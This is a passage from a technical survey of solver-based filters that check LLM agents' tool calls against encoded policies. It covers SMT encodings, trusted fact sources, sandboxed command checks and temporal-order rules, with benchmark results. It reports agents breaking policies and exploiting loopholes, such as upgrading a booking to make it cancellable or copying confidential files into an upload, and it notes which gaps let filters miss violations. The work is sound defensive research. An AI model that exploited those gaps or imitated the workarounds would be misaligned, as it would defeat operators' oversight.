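Some of these calls may have complied with the policy. Winston and colleagues compare the agent's write calls with those expected for each task. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, which uses the same benchmark, counts a write call as wrongful if its name or arguments differ from the expected ones. By that standard, booking the three o'clock flight for a customer who asked for the five o'clock one is a wrongful call, even if the policy allows both bookings. If Winston and colleagues counted similarly, as their comparison suggests, even a perfect encoding of the policy would leave some calls counted as invalid.

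Other calls may have passed because GPT-4o misread a fact. If it reads a Monday booking as Tuesday, the solver correctly applies the rule to the wrong date. The paper does not measure how often this happened. The encoding may still have been too loose in places, and a missing value makes a call more likely to pass under the compliance question.

An audit could separate these causes. For each invalid call, a reviewer would first check whether the written policy permits it. If the policy permits it, the agent chose the wrong permitted action. Otherwise, the reviewer would compare the values given to the solver with the database. A wrong or missing value suggests an error in the extraction step. If all the values are present and correct, the fault is in the encoding. The same audit could explain the lost valid calls, which might result from overly strict rules, misread facts, or an agent running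 out of attempts.

Without such an audit, 29% cannot be taken as the failure rate of solver-based filtering. The solver also may not account for all of the improvement, because the filtered agent received explanations and extra chances to plan that the unfiltered agent did not.

### How Amazon builds an encoding

The service that Winston and colleagues used in their third attempt splits a policy into short passages and has a language model turn each passage into variables and rules. It then combines the results, merging variables with similar meanings and renaming those that share a name but differ in meaning. This lets the service process long documents. In one test, An and colleagues turned 274 pages into 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

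A rule and its exceptions can lose their connection along the way. Near its beginning, the Ryanair policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel although their flight operated. Exceptions come later, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. In simplified form, the generated rules were:

```
(assert (=> (and flight_operated (not travelled))
            (not refund_due)))
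(assert (=> denied_boarding refund_due))
```

If a passenger is denied boarding and the flight leaves without them, the first rule makes `refund_due` false and the second makes it true. The service reported this case as Impossible, its finding for contradictory situations, and listed both rules. Adding `(not denied_boarding)` to the first rule's conditions fixes the conflict.

The service offers several ways to find such errors. An automatic check looks for contradictory rules and unused variables. Fixed templates turn the formulas back into structured English, so someone who can't read solver code can review them without relying on a language model's paraphrase. The solver can also generate test cases. It computes each result from the rules, so a result that a reviewer disagrees with points to an error in the encoding.

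An and colleagues spent several person-hours revising the Ryanair encoding in this way, then tested the old and new versions on 62 statements, about a third of which they had held back during the revision. The share of valid statements that the service confirmed rose from 11 of 44 to 20 of 44, still less than half, and the number of statements it wrongly passed fell from 2 of 18 to none. The test is small, but its results are consistent with the experience of Winston and colleagues that a generated encoding needs human repair.

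### Translating the same text several times

To check a chatbot's answer, the service has to translate the answer too. By default, three language models translate it independently, and a solver checks whether their translations are logically equivalent. "At most 24 hours" and "not more than 24 hours" look different as formulas, but the solver finds that each implies the other, so they count as agreement.

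Each translated claim gets a confidence score, which is the share of translations that imply it. Suppose a chatbot tells a visitor that they cannot afford to enter a park. If two models translate this as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the claims score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, a claim needs a score of 3/3. Neither claim reaches it, so the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.

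This repetition guards only against errors in translating the answer. All three models use the same encoded policy, so if one of its rules is wrong, their translations of the chatbot's answer can match and the service will still return the wrong verdict.

The published figures suggest that many errors have a shared cause. With a single translation, the service wrongly passed 27 of 558 statements, or 4.8%. If three translators made such errors independently at that rate, all three would err on the same statement about once in 9,000 statements. The service should then have wrongly passed at most one of the 558. With three translations, it wrongly passed 10. Most of these probably come from faulty rules or from sentences that all three models misread in the same way.

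The rules themselves can also be formalised repeatedly. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) generates several independent formalisations of the requirements for medical device software and uses disagreement between them to reveal ambiguity. Ryanair's sentence about five-hour delays might well produce both of the readings above. But if every model produces the same reading, the formalisations will agree and the ambiguity will go unnoticed.

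### What "99% soundness" measures

In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. An and colleagues use the word for a measured rate:

soundness = 1 − (statements wrongly marked Valid ÷ all decisions)

Their target is at least 99%, and the first version of the work, which Bayless and colleagues posted in November 2025, already reported exceeding it. In the later version, the strictest setting wrongly passed 10 statements in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%. Most of those decisions concerned valid statements, which cannot be wrongly passed, so the figure depends on the mix of statements in the test. The same ten errors look different against other totals:

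| Total | Number | Share wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 1,689 | 0.6% |
| Statements that should not pass | 558 | 1.8% |
| Statements marked Valid | 179 | 5.6% |

The service also failed to confirm 85% of the valid statements. A system that never marked anything Valid would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score higher on their measure by abstaining, so they also report this second figure. They chose the measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to be wrongly approved. An answer that the service can't confirm can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff. But an action filter that held up 85% of permitted actions would leave most of the work to the staff.

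Nobody had corrected the automatically generated encodings in this test, so a vetted policy may do better. An and colleagues also had three language models judge the statements without a solver and required them to be unanimous. The solver-based service made fewer dangerous errors, wrongly passing 10 statements compared with the judges' 30, but it also confirmed fewer valid statements, 169 compared with 366.

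The title of AWS's product announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), gives a similar number but calls it accuracy. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are right, which An and colleagues put at 42.4% for the strictest setting. The announcement's figure may come from a different test, but a buyer could easily assume the two similar numbers measure the same thing.

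Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each check has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that 100 checks contain no error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made the same point about agents when the company launched AWS Greenlight, its product for controlling them. As Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports, Garman said that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%.

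At the 0.6% rate from the table, 100 checks would produce no wrong approvals about 55% of the time. If none of the 100 statements should pass, perhaps because an attacker wrote them, the relevant rate would be 1.8% and the chance would fall to about 16%. These calculations assume independent errors, but errors caused by a wrong rule are not independent. Most customers will never encounter a loose rule about, say, group bookings, but a customer who discovers it can exploit it every time.

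### Choosing a translation that is strict enough

When translations disagree, taking the most common one is simple, but it may be too loose. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, propose a method that aims to choose a sufficient formula from the candidates, meaning one that allows only what the policy allows. This is an easier goal than an exact translation, and it is enough for a filter. A sufficient formula may refuse some legitimate actions, but it lets no violation through.

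Their example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes several translations:

- both sides must present certificates, and the request must carry a signed token that authorises payments
- both sides must present certificates, and the request must come from an approved network address
- both sides must present certificates
- the request must include some valid credential

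A solver arranges these formulas in an entailment graph, where an arrow from one formula to another means that the first implies the second. Here, the two formulas with an extra requirement both imply the one that requires only certificates, which in turn implies "some valid credential".

The search starts from the strictest formulas that satisfy the sentence and tries to move to looser ones. Suppose it has accepted a formula u and is considering a looser formula v. Since u implies v, everything that v allows is either already allowed by u or belongs to the extra cases

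v ∧ ¬u

If u is sufficient, v is sufficient exactly when these extra cases also comply with the policy. So a language model only has to check the extra cases against the original sentence and its context. If the model classifies them as compliant, the search moves to v; otherwise the search stays at u.

In one version of the example, the service handles credit cards under an industry standard that requires proof of payment-specific authorisation. Dropping the token would admit requests without that proof, so the search keeps the formula with certificates and a token. In another version, the context requires two independent layers of protection without naming them. Both two-layer formulas are sufficient, but the context doesn't settle whether some third mechanism would also be sufficient. The method returns this gap as a formula, which someone can turn into a question for whoever wrote the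 policy.

For the 24-hour rule, let u be "allowed if and only if the booking is at most 24 hours old" and v the faulty version, "if the booking is at most 24 hours old, then allowed". The extra cases that v accepts are bookings older than 24 hours for which cancellation is allowed. A model or a person then has to decide only whether customers may cancel after 24 hours, which is much easier to get right than whether a formula translates the policy faithfully. If the answer is no, the search keeps u, the correct rule.

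Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 20 security properties of AWS services, with experts judging the results. All 20 of the method's choices were safe to enforce. Taking the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of cases, and having a language model pick the most consistent candidate was unsafe in 10%. When they removed the graph and asked the same model about each whole formula, it made an unsafe choice in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. The gain therefore seems to come from breaking the judgement into smaller ones.

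With only twenty cases, a method that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of making no errors. In a further 152 statements, a language model flagged suspicious choices and the researchers inspected only those by hand. They confirmed that three were too weak, and there may be more among the choices they did not inspect.

Acar and Goldweber's machine-checked proof that the method is safe assumes that the language model never wrongly accepts an extra case. A wrong acceptance can let a violation through, while a wrong rejection only makes the filter stricter than necessary.

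### Whether a translation can be known to be right

In IEEE Spectrum's coverage of AWS Greenlight, the computer scientist André Platzer raises a more basic objection, that nobody can ever know that a translation from English is right. Better language models would not remove this difficulty, because proving that a formula matches a sentence requires an exact statement of what the sentence means, and that statement would itself be a formula translated from English. Acar and Goldweber write that any such method, including their own, has to trust some judgement that a formula captures the original text.

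Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems should use formal checkers wherever hard constraints exist and checking takes little computation. If a language model translates the rules incorrectly, a sound checker such as Z3 still reasons correctly from the translation. They compare this with a program that solves Sudoku puzzles from images. Its neural network may misread a digit, but its solver never breaks the rules of Sudoku for the digits it receives.

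Platzer's point still holds under this reply, which is only that the checker removes one of two sources of error. Kong and colleagues list wrong formulations among the known failures of language models that call solvers, and they limit their argument to constraints that people can specify. An airline policy lacks the exact rules of Sudoku, so its specification is the part in doubt.

The value of the reply depends on how often a model misapplies a rule it has interpreted correctly. An and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's wrong answer to the park question, with plausible but flawed reasoning. Newer models reason much better, so removing reasoning errors probably helps less now.

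An encoding has another advantage, which holds even when the model is strong. A model that rereads the policy before every call may misread a clause it has read correctly before, and nobody can correct that mistake in advance. Mistakes in an encoding stay in one place, where a reviewer can find them and fix them for every later call. Until a mistake is fixed, the filter repeats it for every customer the rule covers.

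## Giving the solver correct facts

A wrong fact, unlike a mistake in the rules, may affect only one call, and the solver's answer doesn't reveal it. If a filter asserts that a 30-hour-old booking is 10 hours old, Z3 returns the same answer as for a booking that really is 10 hours old.

A filter can get its facts from a language model that reads the conversation and fills in the solver's variables. It can also query a database, reuse the recorded outputs of tools the agent has already called, or run a program and record what it does. Filters for vehicles and robots rely mostly on sensors.

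### One booking with two ages

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight and writes that they booked it 10 hours ago, but the airline's database shows they booked it 30 hours ago. The customer has confirmed the cancellation but has no insurance, and the airline has not cancelled the flight, so the verdict depends only on the 24-hour limit.

| Source of the booking time | Value of `hours` | Verdict |
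|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the conversation | 10 | permit (wrong) |
| Database lookup when the agent proposes the call | 30 | block |
| Recorded output of an earlier lookup | 30 | block |
| Tool record without such a lookup | missing | permit under the compliance question, block under the proof question |
| Trial run of the cancellation | missing | as above |

A trial run would show which reservation changes, but not when the customer booked it. Sensors have no bearing on this case.

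A better language model would not correct the first row, because the customer wrote 10 hours. Recorded outputs can also be wrong if they are old. If the agent looked up the booking when it was 23 hours old and the customer took two hours to decide, the recorded age would still pass. It is safer to store the booking time and compute the age when the agent proposes the call.

Asserting both values for `hours` would be worse than choosing one, because a filter that uses the proof question without a consistency check would permit the cancellation. Separate variables avoid the contradiction:

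```
(assert (= hours_stated 10.0))   ; from the conversation
(assert (= hours_db 30.0))       ; from the reservation record
(assert (= allowed
  (and confirmed
       (or (<= hours_db 24.0) airline_cancelled insured))))
```

The rule uses only `hours_db`. The agent can still use the other value, for instance to ask whether the customer is thinking of a different booking.

The tool's schema should therefore list a trusted source for each variable, next to its type:

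| Variable | Trusted source |
|---|---|
| `hours_db` | reservation record and system clock |
| `airline_cancelled` | flight status in the database |
| `insured` | reservation record |
| `confirmed` | the customer's reply, or a confirmation button |

People may also lie to a filter, so facts used to allow an action should, where possible, come from a source that neither the user nor the agent can edit. The lookup should use the reservation number in the cancellation call, because if it used a number from the conversation, the filter could check one booking while the tool cancelled another.

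Some facts exist only in the conversation. *PROBE* (2026), which trains models to audit agents in a simulated flight-booking service, has 20 policies. Ordinary code can check 16 of them from tool arguments, tool outputs, the agent's replies and the database. The other four needed a language model's judgement during training, and one of these depends on whether the customer explicitly confirmed. A confirmation button would replace that judgement with a recorded event.

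### How often language models misread facts

In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a language model receives the list of variables but not the policy, and returns the facts as structured data for a logic solver. The model can still misread the text, but it is harder for it to adjust a fact to suit a verdict because it doesn't know, for example, that the limit is 24 hours.

Few measured error rates are available, and they come from related tasks. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a mid-sized model, Qwen 3 30B, to extract values from other models' answers, and found it 95% to 99% accurate depending on the task. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) had two people check statements that a model had extracted for a solver, and reported 92.75% accuracy. The sample was small, and its exact size is unclear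 because the text gives 100 cases but the table adds up to 160. Winston and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the values for their airline filter, but did not measure the model's extraction errors.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of variables in a rule. If a model reads each of the four cancellation variables correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 81% of the time. Some errors don't change the verdict, such as reading 30 hours as 29.

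In the study of contradictions, every faulty extraction resulted in "unknown", so none produced a false "satisfiable". A filter can also return "unknown" when a value is missing or malformed. But no format check will catch a wrong value that is correctly formatted, such as 10 in place of 30.

A filter that relies on a model's reading can do more harm than no filter. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tested this on PM-Bench, a simulated week in which an agent must carry out tasks when certain cues appear. A language model judged which tasks were due from the text and the agent's queries, and a gate refused all other tasks. With the weaker of two models, the gate refused 21.5 choices per run, 16.8 of them correct. The agent's score fell to 0.55, from 0.63 without a gate.

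### Databases and their gaps

The same study's airline gate, which computes each booking's age from the database and the benchmark's simulated clock, did much better. In 100 conversations without the gate, an agent based on Qwen3-235B made 26 changes that broke the encoded rules, but it made none with the gate. A milder version warned the agent once and then let it repeat the call. In one conversation, the agent went on to cancel an ineligible booking because the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation.

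Correct facts about a booking do not show whether the customer meant that booking. Even with the gate, the agent made at least one wrong change in 35 of the 100 conversations, such as choosing the wrong flight or making a change the task did not call for. These changes satisfied every encoded rule.

The database may also be incomplete. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user asking an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, a "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and management may see. Neither its name nor the tool's response reveals this. In 60 such cases, each of five language models committed the violation 54 to 59 times.

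Sentinel, a filter for AI actions, keeps a graph of people, documents and projects with labels such as "HR only". It applies each proposed action to a temporary copy of the graph and checks the result. It then allows the action, blocks it, or asks for clarification if the graph isn't enough to decide. Sentinel uses graph checks rather than an SMT solver, but a solver would need the same facts.

Wu and Gong tested how much Sentinel depends on these facts by deleting random entries from the graph. With the full graph, Sentinel caught every violation in this test. With 90% of the entries it caught 86.8% on average, and with half of them, 51.6%. Some entries mattered far more than others. Removing one frequently used external contact lowered the detection rate by 23.3 percentage points. Sentinel raised no false alarms at any level, so users would have had no wrongly blocked actions to report,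 even when the filter was missing nearly half the violations.

### Facts from the record of tool calls

A database describes bookings or documents, but often doesn't record what the agent has just done with them. *VIGIL* takes these facts from the trace, the record of tool calls so far. It enforces the written instructions in "skills", packages of guidance and scripts that extend what an agent can do.

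VIGIL uses a language model only to draft rules from these instructions. Ordinary code, rather than the model, records what happened by converting each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status, and a limited record of the output. The drafted rules may refer only to actions, argument names and values that appear in the trace, and the code rejects any rule that refers to something else. Z3 then checks the events against the accepted rules.

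In one example, an agent processing dashcam video estimates the camera's motion, uses the estimate to find moving objects, and then validates the final image mask. Its instructions require it to validate the motion estimate before using it. The check on the mask covers a different file, though an agent could easily think it was enough. VIGIL compares the identity of the file the agent used with those of the files it had validated, finds no match, and blocks the step that uses the estimate.

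This only works if the trace is complete, because VIGIL assumes that anything not recorded did not happen. If the trace omits a validation that took place, the filter can block a legitimate next step, and if it omits an upload, the filter can miss a violation.

On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations (95.8%) and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs (10%). Claude Opus 4.6, reading the whole trace as a judge, detected 48 of the violations and wrongly flagged 5 harmless runs. Most of VIGIL's advantage in detection depended on detailed facts. When the researchers removed the arguments from the events, leaving a record that a file had been deleted but not which one, detection fell to 63.9%.

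The remaining errors came from both halves of the design. One rule covered only bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a harmless change to a single appointment. VIGIL also missed a violation inside a script called `secure_archive.py`, because the trace showed only that the agent had run the script. The script wrote an archive and deleted the original without the required integrity check in between.

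Such cases may be more common in practice than in the test. When assembling the 152 runs, the researchers left out any whose traces lacked the evidence needed to judge them. The 95.8% therefore measures performance when the relevant facts are mostly visible.

### When a tool's report is wrong

The archive script also shows why a success message is weak evidence. Despite its name, `secure_archive.py` produced an unencrypted file because the command that should have set the password had no effect. A filter that took "archive created securely" from the script's output would have given the solver a false fact.

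Checking a plan in advance, as *Soteria* does, requires similar trust in each tool's guarantees. If a lookup tool returned the hours since the last change to a booking instead of the hours since the customer made the booking, the proof would still succeed, but the cancellation might break the policy.

The gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* counts a step as done only if there is a receipt, such as a file stamped with the current work-order number. This guards against an agent falsely reporting that it has finished. Similarly, an airline filter could reread the reservation after a cancellation instead of relying on the tool's "success" message. This check can detect that the tool failed to act, but it comes too late to prevent an unwanted effect.

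### What a command does when it runs

The text of a command can reveal even less than a tool's report does. `python report.py` might print a table or send the customer list to a stranger, and a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish the two.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to accept its effects. The sandbox looks like the real file system, but changes go into a temporary layer. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, and holds outgoing network requests at a local gateway. It translates this record into 11 kinds of action, including "read", "copy" and "upload". A monitor written in Lean, rather than an SMT solver, compares the actions with the policy. If the policy permits them, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the network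 requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Consider an agent that runs three commands in a row:

```
curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com     # allowed
cp servers.csv report.txt                          # allowed
curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com     # blocked
```

The first and last commands are identical and upload the same report, but between them the agent copies a confidential list of servers into the report. Tether labels the list "sensitive" from the start and passes the label on to the report during the copy. The policy forbids uploading sensitive files to this site, so the second upload fails.

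These records do not show exactly where data went. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as possibly containing information from the first. This causes some false alarms. For instance, a search through every file on the computer also opens the secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited protected files without being asked to, and the researchers consider those refusals correct. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy, Auto Mode blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether, but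 caught 89.2% of the attacks. Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

The perfect score applies only to cases "within scope", where every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether can model. Tether cannot follow data through background processes or database queries, although a policy can block both outright. It also cannot read encrypted web traffic outside the test environment. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. They also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

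When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked runs are harmless. Based on Tether's figures, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, it would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack it blocked.

### Sensors and hidden states

A vehicle has no database that contains the exact distance to the next car. Suppose a lane change requires a gap of at least 28 metres. The camera's estimate is 30 metres, but the true gap could be anywhere from 24 to 36. If the filter asserts `gap = 30`, the lane change passes. It should instead assert the range:

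```
(assert (and (>= gap 24.0) (<= gap 36.0)))
```

The compliance question still allows the lane change, but the proof question blocks it because the gap could be 25 metres. When a measurement is uncertain, the filter should therefore give the solver a range and ask the proof question.

Shields for reinforcement learning apply the same idea to the states an agent might be in. Suppose a robot could be in either of two rooms, and one has a staircase to the right. The shield removes "move right" until the robot's observations rule out that room. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) computes such shields by satisfiability solving, using only a partial model of the environment. In the study, agents explored safely with a shield, but not when they were given only an estimate of their possible states.

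Tracking every possibility can take a lot of computation. With ten rooms, there are 1,023 different sets of rooms the robot might be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the shield into connected parts, each of which only has to handle sets up to a limited size.

An agent that relies on a camera may be unable to rule out any state completely. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead computes a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%, and uses this set to restrict the agent's actions. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) applies this conformal shield to a simulated taxiing aircraft whose heading and distance from the centre line are uncertain. The shield removes an action if it would be unsafe for at least one combination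 of the possible headings and distances.

A higher probability requires larger sets, which leave fewer permitted actions. The guarantee is local, so the 2025 study separately measured safety over the agent's whole operation. The probability holds only if conditions resemble those in the calibration data. Sets calibrated on camera images from clear days may miss the true state far more often in fog.

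## Rules about sequences of actions

Even with the right rules and facts, a filter can fail if it checks each action on its own. For example, a company may require its agent to confirm a customer's identity before showing an order, but the call that shows the order looks the same whether or not the agent did so. An action can also break no rule itself but make a later violation unavoidable. Accelerating toward a wall doesn't break a rule against collisions, but it can leave a car too little distance to stop.

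### Turning a trace into a formula

The retail tasks in τ-bench include the rule about identity. In one, a customer called Sofia Li gives an order number and asks to return a camera. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this task with an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against a written policy. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer.

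A solver can enforce the rule if the filter gives it the whole trace. Each step gets a number, starting at 0, and functions state which tool ran at that step and with what result. In simplified form, the rule is

∀t (tool(t) = show_order → ∃s (s < t ∧ tool(s) = identify ∧ customer(s) = owner(t)))

where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and → means "if … then". Every step that shows an order needs an earlier step that identified the order's owner.

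Suppose the agent has identified a customer called Mia and now proposes to show Sofia's order. The filter appends the proposed call to the trace as the next step:

tool(0) = identify ∧ customer(0) = Mia ∧ tool(1) = show_order ∧ owner(1) = Sofia

The rule now requires that a step before step 1 identified Sofia. The only earlier step, step 0, identified Mia, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the filter blocks the call. A rule that checked only the order of the two tools would have allowed it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) handles business travel in the same way, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

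Many systems write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the dominant language for specifying what agents may do. The identity rule, without its names, becomes

¬show_order W identify

where W, "weak until", means that the agent may not show an order until it has identified the customer. If it never identifies anyone, it may never show an order.

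### Before and after

Agent-C, the filter that Kamath and colleagues built, has its own language for order rules, which it translates into formulas for Z3. Two rules for a customer-service agent might look like this:

```
Before(show_order(id = x), True, identify(order = y), x == y)
After(lock_account(id = x), True, unlock_account(id = y), x == y)
```

The first rule requires an identity check for an order before the agent shows that order. The second requires the agent to unlock any account that it locks. `True` means that the rule applies to every such call, and replacing it with a condition would limit the rule to calls that meet the condition. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the tools' databases.

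Combining `Before` rules can produce a stricter policy than the writer intended. Someone who wants an identity check and then an order lookup before each refund might write "identity before lookup" and "lookup before refund". But the first rule applies to every lookup, including those unrelated to a refund.

The filter can check a `Before` rule immediately because the rule concerns the past, but an `After` rule concerns calls that the agent has not made yet. When the agent proposes to lock an account, Agent-C therefore applies the compliance question to the future by checking whether the trace, with this call added, could continue in a way that obeys every rule. The agent may lock the account because the solver can add an unlocking call at some later step. The proof question would be too strict because it would require every possible continuation to obey the rules, and an agent can almost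 always break some rule later.

The filter can thus find a missing follow-up only when the agent stops. Agent-C then appends a special event, after which no tool may run, and asks the solver again. If the account is still locked, the run ends in an error and the account stays locked. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) similarly distinguishes a permanent violation, which its filter blocks, from a duty that a later call could still fulfil. MENTOR instead treats "finished" as a call like any other, blocks it while a duty is open, and names a call that would bring the agent closer to fulfilling that duty.

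### Agent-C's check during text generation

With open-weight models, Agent-C has the model generate the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C regenerates only that argument rather than the whole call. Once the call is complete, Z3 checks it together with the trace. If the check fails, Agent-C discards the call and samples another, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.

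Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities that this method needs, so with Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C requests a whole new call whenever one fails the check. Both versions run a call only if it passes, but the one that uses probabilities wastes less output. With the small model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, it used 359 output tokens per invocation, compared with 600 for the other version, and the agent completed 42.1% of tasks instead of 36.5%.

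Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks and 34 adversarial tasks they wrote, in which a customer wants something the policy forbids. Across all 199 tasks, the share of runs that obeyed the encoded rules (conformance) rose with Agent-C from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

The adversarial tasks account for much of the low starting point. Without the filter, Claude conformed on 93.0% of the ordinary retail tasks but on only 23.5% of the adversarial ones. On ordinary tasks alone, the results were as follows:

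| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and obeys the rules. The success rate rose slightly in all four rows. On the airline tasks, Claude had broken a rule in 30% of its runs, but preventing all of these violations raised its success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, so stopping a forbidden call seldom turned a run into a success.

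Weaker models gained more from Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, conformance rose from 37.7% to 100% and success from 25.5% to 53.3%. On airline tasks, the same model succeeded slightly more often with AgentSpec, a simpler rule-based filter, than with Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), but it broke rules in about a fifth of its AgentSpec runs. Ordinary tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than without a filter.

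One adversarial customer paid by credit card and demanded a refund to PayPal. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude attempted the PayPal refund when unfiltered, and Agent-C stopped it. But the encoded rule identifies a gift card by the text "gift_card" in the payment ID. That text doesn't prove that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so a refund can satisfy the encoded rule and still break the written policy.

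### Verifying the whole plan

Agent-C checks each call only when the model proposes it. By then, earlier calls may have taken the task in a bad direction. *Soteria* has a language model write a plan and verifies the plan before any tool runs. The plan is a graph of states. Each state can call a tool, and conditions on the results determine the next state.

A plan for cancelling a reservation might look up the booking, compute its age, and then cancel it if it is at most 24 hours old and refuse otherwise. The airline's policy also requires the agent to check, before cancelling, that the customer has not already flown part of the trip, and this plan omits that check. The verifier logs the calls on each path through the plan. At the end of each path, it tests whether every cancellation in the log has an earlier check for the same reservation with the right result. The path that cancels has no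 such check, so the verifier rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the planner.

These checks run in Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3. Dafny also checks that the plan satisfies each tool's input conditions and cannot get stuck. For example, a plan with one branch for bookings under 24 hours old and another for bookings over 24 hours old would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old.

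The agent may not follow a verified plan. Some plans also still fail verification after eight retries, and the system then uses the best partly verified one. A monitor therefore checks every call at run time by comparing the trace directly with the rules, without a solver.

On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, conformance was 100% for all four models tested, while no other method exceeded 93%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was 88.0% on airline tasks, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative, and 90.4% on retail tasks, compared with 46.5%.

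The monitor contributed more to conformance than the solver did. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, unverified plans led to 13 violations and plans verified by the solver led to 10. With the monitor, there were no violations.

The plans seem to help mainly by giving the agent its next step. On retail tasks that required a change to the database, Opus without a filter or plan made the expected change only 57% of the time. In one case, it made eleven lookups for a simple exchange and then transferred the customer to a person. With a plan, it completed the exchange.

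The size of the gain also depends on how many attempts the planner gets. Over five airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, the average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from 32 cents to about 80.

The proof holds only if the tool descriptions are accurate, so the monitor also compares each result with the tool's description and aborts the run if they conflict. This catches a supposedly cancelled reservation whose status is still "active", but it misses a wrong booking age that looks plausible. The verifier also rejects plans that contain loops.

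Rules about the order of actions can have loopholes. In one run without a filter, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. *Soteria* calls this an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit. But the paper's cancellation rule requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class (or another valid reason), so an agent could satisfy it by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade. To close the loophole, the rule would have to refer to the cabin class at the start of the conversation.

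*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and Eckhoff, 2026) also checks plans before any tool runs, using a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns an example of the violation, which the agent can use to repair the plan.

### Order rules as automata

A filter can also enforce rules about the order of calls without querying a solver for each one. It translates the rules in advance into an automaton, a set of states in which each permitted call leads to the next state. At run time, the filter only has to track the current state and block any call that state doesn't permit.

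*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for general-purpose assistants, where the permitted calls depend on what the user has asked for. A language model turns a request such as "Pay my Acme invoice" into a policy such as "read the invoices, then make one payment to Acme for an amount found there". The model receives only the request and the tool documentation, so a malicious email cannot influence the initial policy. Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton that also stores earlier results, such as the invoice amount. It allows a call only if adding that call to the trace so far gives the beginning of a permitted sequence.

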